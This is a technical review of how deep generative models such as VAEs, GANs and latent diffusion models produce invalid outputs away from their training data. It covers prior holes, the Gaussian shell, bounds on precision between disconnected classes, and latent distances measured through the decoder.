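# Keeping generative models near their training data: decoder uncertainty, latent geometry and density guards

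## Decoders, latent spaces and what it means to leave the training data

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as photographs, molecules or recorded movements, and produces new ones. Most of these models start from a latent space, which is a space of codes, each a list of numbers. A network called the decoder turns each code into a full output. Because the decoder is a mathematical function, it returns an output for every code, including codes unlike any that occurred in training. A chemist searching a latent space for a better molecule, or an animator moving in a straight line between the codes for two poses, can easily reach such codes, and often nothing in the output shows that this has happened.

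Researchers have tried several ways to keep generative models near their training data. Some give the decoder a usable measure of uncertainty or redefine the distance between two codes. Others discard suspect samples or restrict where a search may go. All build on a few common models and on a distinction between two distributions of codes.

### Three kinds of generative model

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which pairs the decoder with a second network, the encoder. The encoder takes a data point x and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each latent coordinate. These define a narrow Gaussian distribution over codes, q(z|x). During training, the VAE draws a code z from q(z|x) and passes it to the decoder, which returns a distribution over outputs, p(x|z).

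For real-valued data the output distribution is usually Gaussian as well. The decoder then has a mean network, which outputs the picture, and a variance network, which outputs the expected size of the error in each pixel. In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) informally surveyed public VAE code and found it common to omit the variance network and fix the variance at one everywhere.

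The remaining ingredient is the prior, p(z), a fixed distribution over codes. It is normally a standard Gaussian, in which every coordinate independently has mean zero and variance one. Training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is high when the decoder can rebuild x from its code. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Here it penalizes the encoder's distribution over codes for departing from the prior. Generating something new doesn't require the encoder, since the decoder can decode a code drawn from the prior.

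A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes training two networks against each other. The generator, which is the GAN's decoder, turns codes drawn from the prior into samples. The discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the training data, and the generator is trained to make that estimate wrong. In the ideal case, the only solution is for the generator to reproduce the data distribution and the discriminator to output one half everywhere. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) stresses that the generator must be differentiable but has few other requirements. Training never needs a formula for the probability density of the outputs, so a trained generator usually doesn't have one.

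Diffusion models generate an image in many steps, whereas a VAE or a GAN uses one. Training adds Gaussian noise to an image at a randomly chosen level and fits a network to predict that noise by minimizing squared error. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. This takes a lot of compute on pixels, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran the procedure in the latent space of an autoencoder. They trained the autoencoder first, in one variant with only a slight KL penalty, then trained a diffusion model on its codes. A single pass through the decoder turns a finished code into an image. A learned distribution of codes thus replaces the VAE's fixed Gaussian. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) notes that the decoder's reconstruction quality sets an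 upper bound on image quality. The decoder also produces an image when denoising ends at a code unlike those the encoder produces.

### The prior and the aggregate posterior

A VAE's decoder trains on codes from the aggregate posterior, q(z), which is the distribution of codes pooled across the whole training set, encoder noise included. At generation time, it receives codes from the prior instead. This would not matter if the two distributions matched.

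The training objective only partly pulls the aggregate posterior and the prior together. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed, 2018) shows that the KL penalty, averaged over the data, is the sum of the divergence between aggregate posterior and prior and the mutual information between codes and data, which is how much a code reveals about its input. Good reconstruction needs that information, so it favors narrow, separate clouds of codes, which do not add up to a smooth Gaussian. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2022) attributes the mismatch to this trade-off, which leaves regions of low or zero density where nothing constrains the decoder.

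Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation and optimization*, analyzes a VAE with two equally common kinds of data, whose codes form one-dimensional Gaussians centered at m and −m with standard deviation s. At the optimum m² + s² = 1, so the aggregate posterior has mean zero and variance one, like the prior, but it is still a different distribution. If m = 3s, for example, m is about 0.95 and s is about 0.32. At z = 0, where the prior is densest, the prior's density is then about 28 times the aggregate posterior's. The band from −0.3 to 0.3 contains 24% of draws from the prior and 2% of the encoded data.

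The prior can also underrepresent part of the data. When Kalinin's model weights reconstruction heavily, a class that makes up 5% of the data gets only 0.2% of the prior's probability, so random generation will seldom produce it.

Rosca and colleagues measured the divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it was 44.7 for one choice of output distribution and 256.7 for a more flexible choice that reconstructed better. More flexible encoder distributions did not close the gap. They then decoded samples from the prior that had low density under the aggregate posterior. The resulting colored digits had thickened strokes, and the faces and photographs had stark white backgrounds. These low-density samples were scattered throughout the prior, so one cannot avoid them by excluding a single region.

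Aneja, Schwing and colleagues (2020) call this the prior hole problem in *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors*. It raises the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares feature statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they agree. In *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary VAE on 64-pixel celebrity faces and then fitted a new prior to its codes. Resampling from the learned prior lowered FID from 48.73 to 35.90. Aneja and colleagues scored 36.01 on the same dataset by reconstructing real faces with a VAE, so the encoder supplied every code. This comparison across papers is loose, but it suggests that badly placed codes account for a good part of what people dislike about VAE samples.

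According to *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023), raising the weight on the KL penalty to remove holes causes posterior collapse instead, in which some latent coordinates stop carrying any information about the input. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reports that plain VAEs for text had no holes, and that holes appeared when existing remedies for posterior collapse were added. This fits the same trade-off, because codes that carry little information about the data can easily match the prior.

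A GAN does not have this mismatch, because its generator is trained on codes drawn from the prior. It can still produce bad outputs from such codes, such as blends of separate classes.

### Uncertainty, and outputs that are confident but invalid

Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data themselves, so repeated measurements vary no matter how many have already been made. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data in some region, and more data there would reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is the relevant kind for detecting a latent code far from the training set.

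A VAE's variance network estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and it learns to do so only at codes where there are data. Elsewhere it extrapolates, just as the mean network does. Arvanitidis and colleagues plotted the estimates and found them arbitrary away from the data, high in some empty regions and low in others. Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires knowing how much different decoders that are all consistent with the data disagree at a given code. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024) point out in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* that, although VAEs are described in terms of priors and posteriors, ordinary training produces only a single set of decoder weights and so cannot measure this disagreement.

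A standard GAN generator provides neither estimate. It maps each latent code to a single output without a variance, and training produces only one set of weights. Sampling many codes gives varied outputs, but that variation doesn't measure the uncertainty in any one output. The discriminator scores realism, but it is a separate network, and if training reaches its ideal end point, it gives every input the same score.

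An output is *confident but invalid* when the decoder produces something sharp and specific from a code where it had no training data, and the result is not a legitimate example of its kind. Real data tend to lie near a data manifold, a thin and possibly disconnected set within the space of all possible outputs. For example, most arrangements of pixels are not pictures of anything. How sharp an output is has little to do with whether it lies near that set.

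Generative models are useful because they produce good outputs that are not in the training set, so an uncovered code is not always a failure. Kalinin mapped a two-dimensional latent space trained on handwritten digits and observed that a point can be probable under the prior, have little data near it, and still decode to an image that a classifier labels with confidence. Distance from the data is a warning sign, but an outside check is needed to determine whether the output is good.

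### How to tell whether an output is valid

Validity usually means the share of outputs that pass such a check. For molecules, the check is often a parser, a program that reads the decoded string and tests whether it is grammatical and gives each atom a possible number of bonds. Parsers are fast and consistent, but a molecule can pass one and still be unstable, impossible to make or poisonous.

For images, researchers often run a separate classifier and use its confidence as the score. Kalinin cautions that this confidence does not measure physical validity, and that a low score may reflect a mixture of classes, blur or some other decoding error. The classifier is also a neural network with limited training data, so it can be confidently wrong about an odd input for much the same reason that the decoder produced it.

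Expert filters, whether human judges or written rules such as lists of unwanted chemical groups, come closer to what users care about. But human judges are slow and disagree with each other, and rules written for familiar cases can reject a real discovery. Kalinin describes how this could happen in materials science, where a rare but real state may lie in the ambiguous zone between two common ones, so a filter that removed everything ambiguous would reject it.

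Precision and recall measure the performance of the generator as a whole. Precision is the share of its samples that fall within the support of the real data, and recall is the share of real data that fall within the support of its samples. Suppose the data contain the ten digits in equal numbers. A generator that draws only 1s, all of them realistic and as varied as those in the data, has perfect precision and a recall of about 10%. A generator that covers all ten digits but produces a smudge one time in three has high recall and a precision of about 67%. FID combines both kinds of failure into one number.

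Nobody knows the true support, so researchers commonly estimate it by drawing a ball around each real example in the feature space of a pretrained network, with a radius set by the distance to its nearest neighbors. Both scores therefore depend on the features and on the size of the balls. An outlier gets a large ball, so poor samples near it can count as inside the support. A generator that copied its training set would do very well on both scores.

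### The Gaussian shell

Even a prior without holes can be misleading, because samples from a Gaussian in hundreds of dimensions rarely fall near its mean. *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak, 2018) works through the geometry. The squared length of a code is the sum of its D squared coordinates, each of which averages one, so the length, or norm, is close to √D. In 512 dimensions the norm is about 22.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around the origin.

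The density is highest at the origin, where it is roughly 10¹¹¹ times the density on the shell. Samples almost never land near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. Nearly all samples fall in the distribution's typical set, which in high dimension need not contain the densest point.

The midpoint of two independent samples has variance one half in each coordinate, so its squared norm averages 256 and its norm is about 16, more than nine standard deviations inside the shell. The chance that a draw from the prior has a norm of 16 or less is below one in 10²¹, so training will not have included such a code. A straight line between two samples therefore leaves the region on which the generator trained, even though the prior density is higher at the midpoint than at either end.

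Spherical interpolation is the simple fix. It follows an arc instead of a chord:

$$z(\lambda)=\frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,z_1+\frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,z_2,$$

where Ω is the angle between the two codes and λ runs from 0 to 1. The formula dates from Ken Shoemake's work on animating rotations in 1985, and Tom White recommended it for generative models in 2016. Independent samples in high dimension are nearly perpendicular. Halfway along, each code therefore gets a weight of about 0.71 where the straight line gives it 0.5, which brings the norm back to 22.6.

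The straight line may do less harm than the arithmetic suggests. Leśniak and colleagues trained a convolutional GAN on celebrity faces, with latent spaces of up to 200 dimensions, and decoded lines running through the origin. The images near the origin still looked like faces, though they were noisy at 200 dimensions. In a related test, codes from inside the shell gave meaningful but less varied images. The GAN became able to decode such codes late in training, and the researchers suspect that earlier reports of bad results came from stopping too soon or from weak architectures. They could not explain why it worked. Codes far outside the shell gave unrealistic images with oversaturated colors, which they tentatively attributed to activations that keep growing with the size of the input.

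Spherical interpolation corrects only the norm. It uses no information from the decoder or the data, so in a VAE the arc can cross a hole in the aggregate posterior even though every point on it is typical of the prior. In a two-dimensional latent space, the prior has hardly any shell for the arc to follow, but the aggregate posterior still has holes. When the endpoints belong to different classes, the arc must also pass through whatever the decoder puts between them.

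## Why continuous decoders must produce some invalid outputs

A GAN's generator trains on the same distribution of codes that it receives when generating images, yet it still blends classes. This happens because neural network decoders are almost always continuous functions, so the output cannot jump as the code moves. Suppose one code decodes to a 3 and another to a 7. The output changes gradually along the line between the two codes, so if no real image lies partway between a 3 and a 7, some codes on that line must decode to something that is neither. The Gaussian prior has positive density at all of these codes, so random sampling will sometimes pick codes near them.

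Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) explain this using topology in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*. A set is connected if it doesn't fall into separate pieces, and a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. The support of a Gaussian is the whole latent space, which is connected, so the support of the generated outputs is connected too, whatever weights the generator has learned. In their smallest example, the real data take only the values −2 and 2, and the codes are uniform between −1 and 1. A perfect generator would jump from −2 to 2 at a single code, but a continuous generator that reaches both values must also produce every value in between.

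A continuous generator can avoid invalid outputs only by leaving out part of the data. If it produces only one of two classes, its outputs don't have to cross the gap between them. This is one explanation for mode dropping, the tendency of GANs to leave out whole categories. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) extends the impossibility result to continuous generative networks in general, including VAEs, where it applies to the decoder's mean network.

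Topology alone doesn't determine how often invalid outputs occur, because a generator could cross the gap so abruptly that only one sample in a billion falls inside it. Estimating how often they occur requires a limit on how steep the generator can be.

### How much of the prior the gaps take up

That limit is the Lipschitz constant, L, which bounds how far the output can move per unit of movement in the code. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, used it to bound precision. Their two-class theorem assumes a standard Gaussian prior and a generator with Lipschitz constant at most L. The data lie on two separate manifolds, equally probable and a distance D apart, and the generator samples both equally often. The precision α must then satisfy

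$$\alpha+\frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)^2\right)\le 1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. When D = L, α cannot exceed about 0.64.

The proof is short enough to follow in words. Two codes that decode to different classes have outputs at least D apart, so the codes themselves must be at least D/L apart. A buffer at least that wide therefore separates the two classes in latent space, and every code inside the buffer decodes to something invalid. The question becomes how little probability such a buffer can hold. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality answers it: flat boundaries are the cheapest. The best buffer is a flat slab centered on the origin, which gives

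$$\alpha\le 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2L}\right).$$

At D = L, precision can be at most 61.7%, slightly below the published figure because the theorem replaces the last step with a simpler approximation. A generator ten times as steep could reach 96%. If D were four times L, precision could not exceed 5%.

The same inequality implies that mode dropping allows higher precision. With D = L, a generator that gives one class only 5% of its samples can move the slab into the tail of the Gaussian, which raises the upper bound on precision from 62% to 79%. If the generator drops the class altogether, the bound no longer applies.

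For M classes, Tanielian and colleagues assume equal probabilities and gaps of at least D. They also assume that the latent regions belonging to the classes, each widened by D/2L, divide the whole latent space into equal shares. As M grows, their bound approaches

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(\beta M)}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{D}{2L},$$

where β is recall. With recall fixed, the bound falls to zero as M grows, but slowly. For small M the published bound is loose, and applying the isoperimetric inequality to each class in turn, as their proof does, gives lower ceilings. At D = L, these are about 37% for ten classes, 24% for a hundred and 17% for a thousand.

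Tanielian and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic experiments on two-dimensional data, where they varied the number of classes and the distance D between them. Precision was close to zero with 25 classes and D = 27. With nine clusters at least 9 apart, precision rose during training and then flattened at around 80%. The generator grew steeper until precision stopped improving, and longer training did not remove the remaining samples between clusters.

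*Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2022) uses a newer mathematical result by Milman and Neeman to divide a Gaussian among three or more classes with the least probability near the boundaries. If the latent space has d dimensions and there are at most d + 1 classes, the best division assigns each code to the nearest of several equidistant points, one per class. For three classes in three dimensions, the boundaries are flat and meet along a line through the origin, like the blades of a propeller. A GAN trained on three digits with a three-dimensional latent space learned nearly this arrangement without explicit guidance, and a classifier was unsure of the outputs along the boundaries. Training therefore seems to find a good layout, but even the best layout has boundaries. Under assumptions that include a sufficiently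 steep generator, Issenhuth and colleagues also proved that the unavoidable loss of precision grows at least in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of classes.

### Walls between classes in a VAE

A VAE produces blends for a more specific reason, which Kalinin works out exactly in the two-class model introduced earlier. Each class has a single prototype, a or −a. These could be, for example, two images with their average subtracted. Their codes form the two Gaussians centered at m and −m with standard deviation s.

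Where the two Gaussians overlap, the decoder cannot tell which prototype a code came from. Squared error penalizes large mistakes heavily, so the best response is to output the average of the prototypes, weighted by the probability of each given the code. For two Gaussians this works out to

$$f^*(z)=a\tanh(z/\ell),\qquad \ell=\frac{s^2}{m}.$$

The decoder returns a when z is large and positive, −a when z is large and negative, and zero, the average of the two prototypes, at z = 0. If the prototypes were images of two digits, the output at z = 0 would show both superimposed at half strength. This output is already optimal, so more capacity or longer training would not remove the blend.

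Kalinin calls the transition zone a wall and defines it as the codes where neither class has a probability above 0.9. Its size depends on k = m²/s², the squared separation in units of the posterior width. In the earlier example, m is 0.95, s is 0.32, k is 9 and ℓ is about 0.105, so the wall runs from about −0.116 to 0.116. It contains about 9% of prior samples but about 0.4% of the encoded data, so a code drawn from the prior is about 24 times as likely to fall in the wall as a code seen in training.

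A continuous decoder with the same maximum slope, a/ℓ, could do at most slightly better. By the isoperimetric argument, any decoder that is no steeper than this and is equally likely to produce either class must send at least 6.7% of prior samples to outputs as ambiguous as those in the wall.

A natural remedy is to weaken the KL penalty so that the encoder can pull the classes apart. In Kalinin's model the balance depends on one number, R = a²/(2βσ²), where β is the weight on the KL penalty and σ² is the decoder's output variance. Weaker regularization means a larger R. But the overlap between the classes shrinks roughly as e^(−k/2), so a modest increase in separation removes nearly all of the reconstruction error. Beyond that, separating the classes further gains almost nothing and still costs something in the KL term. The best k therefore grows only with the logarithm of R, and the wall's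 width shrinks roughly as

$$\ell\approx\frac{1}{2\ln R}.$$

Raising R from 10 to 10,000 by cutting the KL weight a thousandfold reduces the share of prior samples in the wall from about 11% to 4%. The share of training codes there falls much faster, because it is roughly the prior samples' share divided by R. At R = 10,000, only about four training codes in a million fall inside the wall, so a real network would have almost no examples from which to learn even the optimal blend. Stronger regularization also fails, because it widens the wall until, at R = 1/2, the two classes merge and the code no longer distinguishes them.

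Kalinin tested these formulas on small VAEs trained on images of the digits 0 and 1, using four regularization strengths and three random starts for each. Stronger regularization drew the class means together, as predicted, but the measured wall became narrower rather than wider, contrary to the theory. He attributes this partly to the measurement, which used only the centers of the encoder's Gaussians and ignored their spread. The decoded images passed through intermediate shapes between the two digits, but the law for the width of the wall remains unconfirmed outside the toy model.

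### What happens to rare classes

Unequal class sizes make the problem worse. At the optimum the average code is zero, so a class with 5% of the data must sit 19 times as far from the origin as a class with the other 95%. Its Gaussian is also much narrower, because a wide Gaussian reduces the KL term for every data point in its class, and the common class has far more points. The rare class therefore occupies a small region in the tail of the prior. This explains the 0.2% share of prior samples mentioned earlier, which Kalinin obtained at R = 1,000. At R = 10 the share is about 0.9%, still less than a fifth of the class's frequency in the data. The decoder may still reconstruct the rare class well.

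A rare class may also never separate. For a class with 1% of the data, a separate region gives a lower loss once R exceeds about 1.9, but the merged arrangement remains a local minimum until R reaches about 12.6. Between these values, training that starts from the merged arrangement can stay there, so the outcome depends on the random initialization.

A rare class is easier to represent when it resembles a blend of two common ones. Kalinin used circles and squares as the common shapes and a rounded square as the rare one. The decoder already produces something like a rounded square in the wall between the other two. When the rare shape made up 3% of the data and the circle–square coupling was R = 10, it formed its own layer between the common classes and received 5.6% of the prior, so random generation would produce it more often than it occurs in the data.

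### Are real data really disconnected?

The theorems depend on the premise that the data fall into separate pieces, which Khayatkhoei and colleagues say they assumed and did not verify. They consider it reasonable for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, apart from a few ambiguous 4s and 9s.

Issenhuth and colleagues tried to check whether image data form separate clusters. They computed image features with a pretrained network, grouped the images with k-means and trained a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. It was 98.1% accurate on MNIST and 93.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs. This is weak evidence of separation, because k-means always draws flat boundaries between its groups, so a linear classifier given the same features could tell them apart well even if the data formed one continuous cloud.

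*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) offers a better test. It compares a single generative model with a set of models, one for each class or cluster, trained with the same total compute. The separate models did better. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), which reviews this work, images of one class seem to share a common support, while different classes have disconnected ones. The estimated number of dimensions also varied from class to class, so the separate models could have done better simply because each can adapt to the complexity of its own class, rather than because the supports are disconnected.

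Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, regard the question as open for natural images. They suggest that GANs may do well on celebrity faces because faces form a single mode, or at least have no well-separated ones. Their own theory, however, shows that strict disconnection matters less than it might seem. Consider an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation σ. Its support is connected, because a Gaussian has some density everywhere. To reproduce it exactly, a generator still needs

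$$L\ge\sigma\exp\!\left(\frac{\|m_1-m_2\|^2}{8\sigma^2}\right),$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the two centers. With σ = 1 and centers at ±3, L must be at least 90. With centers at ±10, it must be at least 5 × 10²¹, which no usable network could reach. Sparse data between classes are enough to cause trouble.

Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE and a GAN on the ±10 case. The VAE produced two recognizable clusters with many samples between them. The GAN produced few samples in the gap but missed parts of the clusters. Each model produced about as few samples in the gap as its Lipschitz constant allowed, and the GAN's generator was much steeper. When they limited the steepness of a GAN's generator with spectral normalization, a common way to stabilize training, it produced only one cluster. Allowing steeper generators let the GAN produce both clusters but made training less stable.

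A diffusion model trained on the same data avoided both failures. It applies its network many times, so its final output can change very sharply with its input even if each step is fairly gentle. This relaxes the limit but doesn't remove it, because a sampler that takes a finite number of steps can still leave outputs between the modes, as Kalinin notes.

On real images of 3s and 7s, the VAE again generated images that fell between the two digits, but all three models performed better than they had on an artificial mixture of noisy copies of two digits. Salmona and colleagues suggest this is because the real digits were less separated. The size of the problem therefore depends on the dataset, and the toy examples probably overstate it.

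### Splitting the generator, the prior or the labels

If the problem comes from applying one continuous map to one Gaussian, one solution is to use several maps. Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained a set of generators with separate weights, along with another network that predicted which generator had made each sample. They rewarded the generators for producing samples that this network could tell apart, which pushed the generators toward different parts of the data.

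If there are too few generators, some must still bridge several classes, and if there are too many and all are used equally often, several have to share one class and leave parts of it uncovered. Khayatkhoei and colleagues therefore learned how often to use each generator, which let the surplus ones fall out of use. They tested this on a mixture of 20,000 faces and 20,000 bedrooms. A single generator sometimes produced pictures that were part face and part bedroom. Five generators used equally often produced no such hybrids, but the redundant ones made images that resembled nothing in the data. Learning how often to use each generator fixed this problem too. Average FID improved from 8.30 with one generator to 7.96 with five used equally often and 7.67 with learned frequencies.

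A mixture prior keeps the single generator but replaces the Gaussian with several, ideally one for each class. In Kalinin's model, changing only the prior, to match the two encoded clusters, reduces the share of samples that land in the wall at k = 9 from 9% to 0.4%. The wall remains, and a path between the classes still crosses it. A mixture of Gaussians also has positive density everywhere, so the outputs are still connected in the strict sense. If the mixture has fewer components than the data have classes, some walls must run through well-populated regions.

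Tanielian and colleagues compared both remedies with an ordinary GAN on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Single generator, Gaussian prior | 91.2% | 93.7% |
| MNIST | Mixture prior | 89.0% | 93.6% |
| MNIST | Mixture of generators | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Single generator, Gaussian prior | 86.3% | 88.2% |
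| Fashion-MNIST | Mixture prior | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mixture of generators | 87.4% | 88.1% |

The gains in precision are at most about two points, and the mixture prior made MNIST worse. Most of the samples that failed the precision test with a single generator would presumably have failed with the mixtures too, so gaps between classes can't be the whole story, unless the mixtures were splitting the data badly. The baseline is also far better than the theory's more dramatic examples. By the isoperimetric bound, a generator with 91% precision over ten equal classes must have an L nearly ten times the gap between them. (The comparison is rough, because measured precision counts anything close enough to a real example as valid.)

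Class conditioning gives the generator a discrete label along with the code, so the generator can jump from one class to another without passing through anything in between. Tanielian and colleagues point out that this reduces the problem in BigGAN, a large GAN trained on labeled photographs, but doesn't eliminate it, because one label may cover several distinct kinds of picture. They found spurious samples for the class "bubble", whose images come from many different settings, and for other classes. Conditioning also requires labels, which a chemist exploring unfamiliar molecules may not have.

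### Gaps between classes and extrapolation beyond the data

None of these remedies addresses codes that lie far outside all the data. Continuity forces a decoder to produce something invalid between two separate classes, but it doesn't determine the output at these distant codes. A model trained only on faces might have no gaps between classes and still produce a distorted face from a code well outside the Gaussian shell.

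In Kalinin's two-prototype model, all invalid outputs are blends, and extrapolation does no harm. At z = 4, the code is nearly ten posterior standard deviations from the nearest class mean, yet the decoder returns prototype a almost exactly. Extrapolation becomes a problem once the members of a class vary, for example in how far a digit slants. In Kalinin's extension to a single continuous factor, the optimal decoder is linear within a class, so moving outward keeps increasing the slant, eventually past anything in the data. A trained network is even less constrained that far out, since its behavior there depends on its architecture and on how training happened to go.

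The two kinds of failure can also differ in how quickly the output changes as the code moves. In a gap it changes quickly, so Tanielian and colleagues could remove many blends by discarding the samples where the generator is steepest. Far beyond the data the output may hardly change at all, as at the flat ends of the tanh curve, and steepness then can't be used to detect the failure.

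## Measuring latent distance through the decoder

A step of fixed length in latent space can change the output a lot in one place and hardly at all in another, so latent distance is a poor guide to how different two outputs are. An alternative is to measure the length of a path by adding up how much the decoded output changes along it. The shortest path under this measure may follow the data, even though a straight line in latent space often doesn't, but that depends on how the decoder behaves where there are no data.

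Latent coordinates are also partly arbitrary. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, demonstrates this with a swirl that rotates each code z about the origin by sin(π‖z‖) radians. The rotation doesn't change a code's distance from the origin, and the Gaussian prior is the same in every direction, so swirled samples from the prior still follow the prior. If the decoder first undoes the swirl, the VAE generates exactly the same distribution of outputs and fits the data equally well. (An encoder limited to Gaussian clouds may suit one version slightly better, but the generative model itself gives no reason to prefer either.)

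The swirl changes the distances between codes. For example, suppose two codes lie on the same ray from the origin, at distances 0.5 and 1.5. The swirl turns each by 57 degrees, in opposite directions, so the distance between them grows from 1 to 1.77. The straight line between them now decodes to a different sequence of outputs.

Retraining a model can have a similar effect. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy et al., 2025) trained two models from scratch on the same measurements of gene activity in cells. Both produced similar clusters, but the distances between the clusters differed considerably.

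### The pull-back metric

Let f be the decoder's mean network and J(z) its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each latent coordinate. For a small step Δ, the output moves by approximately J(z)Δ. The squared distance it moves is therefore

$$\|f(z+\Delta)-f(z)\|^2\approx\Delta^\top M(z)\,\Delta,\qquad M(z)=J(z)^\top J(z).$$

M is the pull-back metric, which carries the output space's measure of distance back to the latent space. It is a Riemannian metric, meaning a rule for measuring small steps that varies smoothly from place to place. Where M is four times the identity matrix, for example, a small step counts double. The length of a latent curve γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, is

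$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^\top M(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt,$$

where γ̇ is the curve's velocity. This is simply the length of the decoded curve. The shortest curve between two codes is a geodesic, and its length is the distance between them. The swirl has no effect on these distances, because the decoded curves stay the same.

In Kalinin's two-class model, about 80% of the decoded distance between the classes falls inside the wall, so the metric identifies the gap well. But the metric is close to zero at the flat ends of the tanh curve, where a path can move far from the data while adding almost no decoded distance.

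Syrota and Zainchkovskyy's team proved that geodesic distances do not depend on the arbitrary choice of latent coordinates. Two models that produce the same distribution have the same geodesic distance between corresponding codes, provided their decoders are smooth, have full-rank Jacobians, cover the same set of outputs and never send two different codes to the same output. Straight-line latent distances can have this property only if the decoded surface has zero curvature. A VAE's decoder may send two different codes to the same output, so the theorem does not cover VAEs in general.

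The team also retrained each of two models 30 times and measured the distances between 100 fixed pairs of test images. One model, trained on three kinds of digit, met the theorem's conditions. The other was an ordinary VAE trained on celebrity faces. In both models, geodesic distances varied less from run to run. The team made this claim the null hypothesis of its significance test, so the reported p-values of 1.00 cannot establish it, but the t statistics of −8.6 and −22.3 strongly support it.

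Latent distance measured through the decoder depends on how we measure distance between its outputs. For images, JᵀJ adds up squared pixel differences, so a small shift of a striped shirt counts as a large change. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* notes that the pull-back metric inherits such weaknesses.

The same 2026 paper adds that measuring distance in an ordinary classifier's features makes the distance sensitive to adversarial changes, small alterations that fool the classifier. The choice of distance measure can also change the path. When Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, measured distance by a digit classifier's output probabilities, the resulting paths passed through as few digit classes as possible.

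### Computing a geodesic

Length is awkward to minimize directly, because a curve has the same length however fast one moves along it. The usual approach is to minimize the curve's energy instead:

$$E(\gamma)=\frac12\int_0^1\dot\gamma(t)^\top M(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)\,dt.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a curve's energy is at least half its squared length, with equality only when the decoded output moves at constant speed. A curve with the least energy is therefore a shortest curve.

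In practice, one decodes T + 1 points along the curve, γ₀ to γ_T, and approximates the energy by

$$E\approx\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\|f(\gamma_{i+1})-f(\gamma_i)\|^2.$$

This avoids computing M because it requires only decoded outputs. In their earlier work on decoder ensembles, Syrota and colleagues describe the curve with a cubic spline, a smooth curve controlled by a few coefficients. They fix the endpoints and adjust the coefficients by gradient descent.

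Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, start with points on a straight line and move them directly. Each step pulls a decoded point toward the midpoint of its two neighbors, as far as the decoder's surface allows, which shortens the path. *Curveball Steering* (2026) also optimizes the points directly, using a metric averaged over several decoders. It adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to this average, so moving in any direction adds some length.

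The points must be close together because the sum measures only the direct jumps between consecutive decoded outputs. A curve with too few points could skip over a region that would add a lot to its length. Gradient descent can also settle on a path that no small change would shorten, even though a much shorter one runs around the other side of an obstacle. Michelis and Becker therefore claim only that their curves are shorter than the straight line.

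The classical alternative is to solve the geodesic equation,

$$\ddot\gamma^i=-\sum_{j,k}\Gamma^i_{jk}(\gamma)\,\dot\gamma^j\dot\gamma^k,$$

where the coefficients Γ depend on the inverse of M and on its first derivatives, and hence on the decoder's second derivatives. Both endpoints are fixed but the initial direction is unknown, so a solver can't simply step forward from one end. Arvanitidis, Hauberg and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Robust Shortest Paths on Manifolds Learned from Data*, explain why standard solvers often fail here. A metric learned from limited data changes rapidly and irregularly, and the derivatives that the solver relies on become numerically unstable.

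Their own method avoids those derivatives. It starts with a guess at the curve, uses the equation to calculate the acceleration at a set of points, fits a new curve to those accelerations, and repeats until the curve satisfies the equation. One advantage of working with the equation is that any remaining mismatch shows how far the curve is from a solution. But a solution need not be the shortest path overall, and Michelis and Becker found that solving the equation took more computation than minimizing energy without consistently producing shorter curves.

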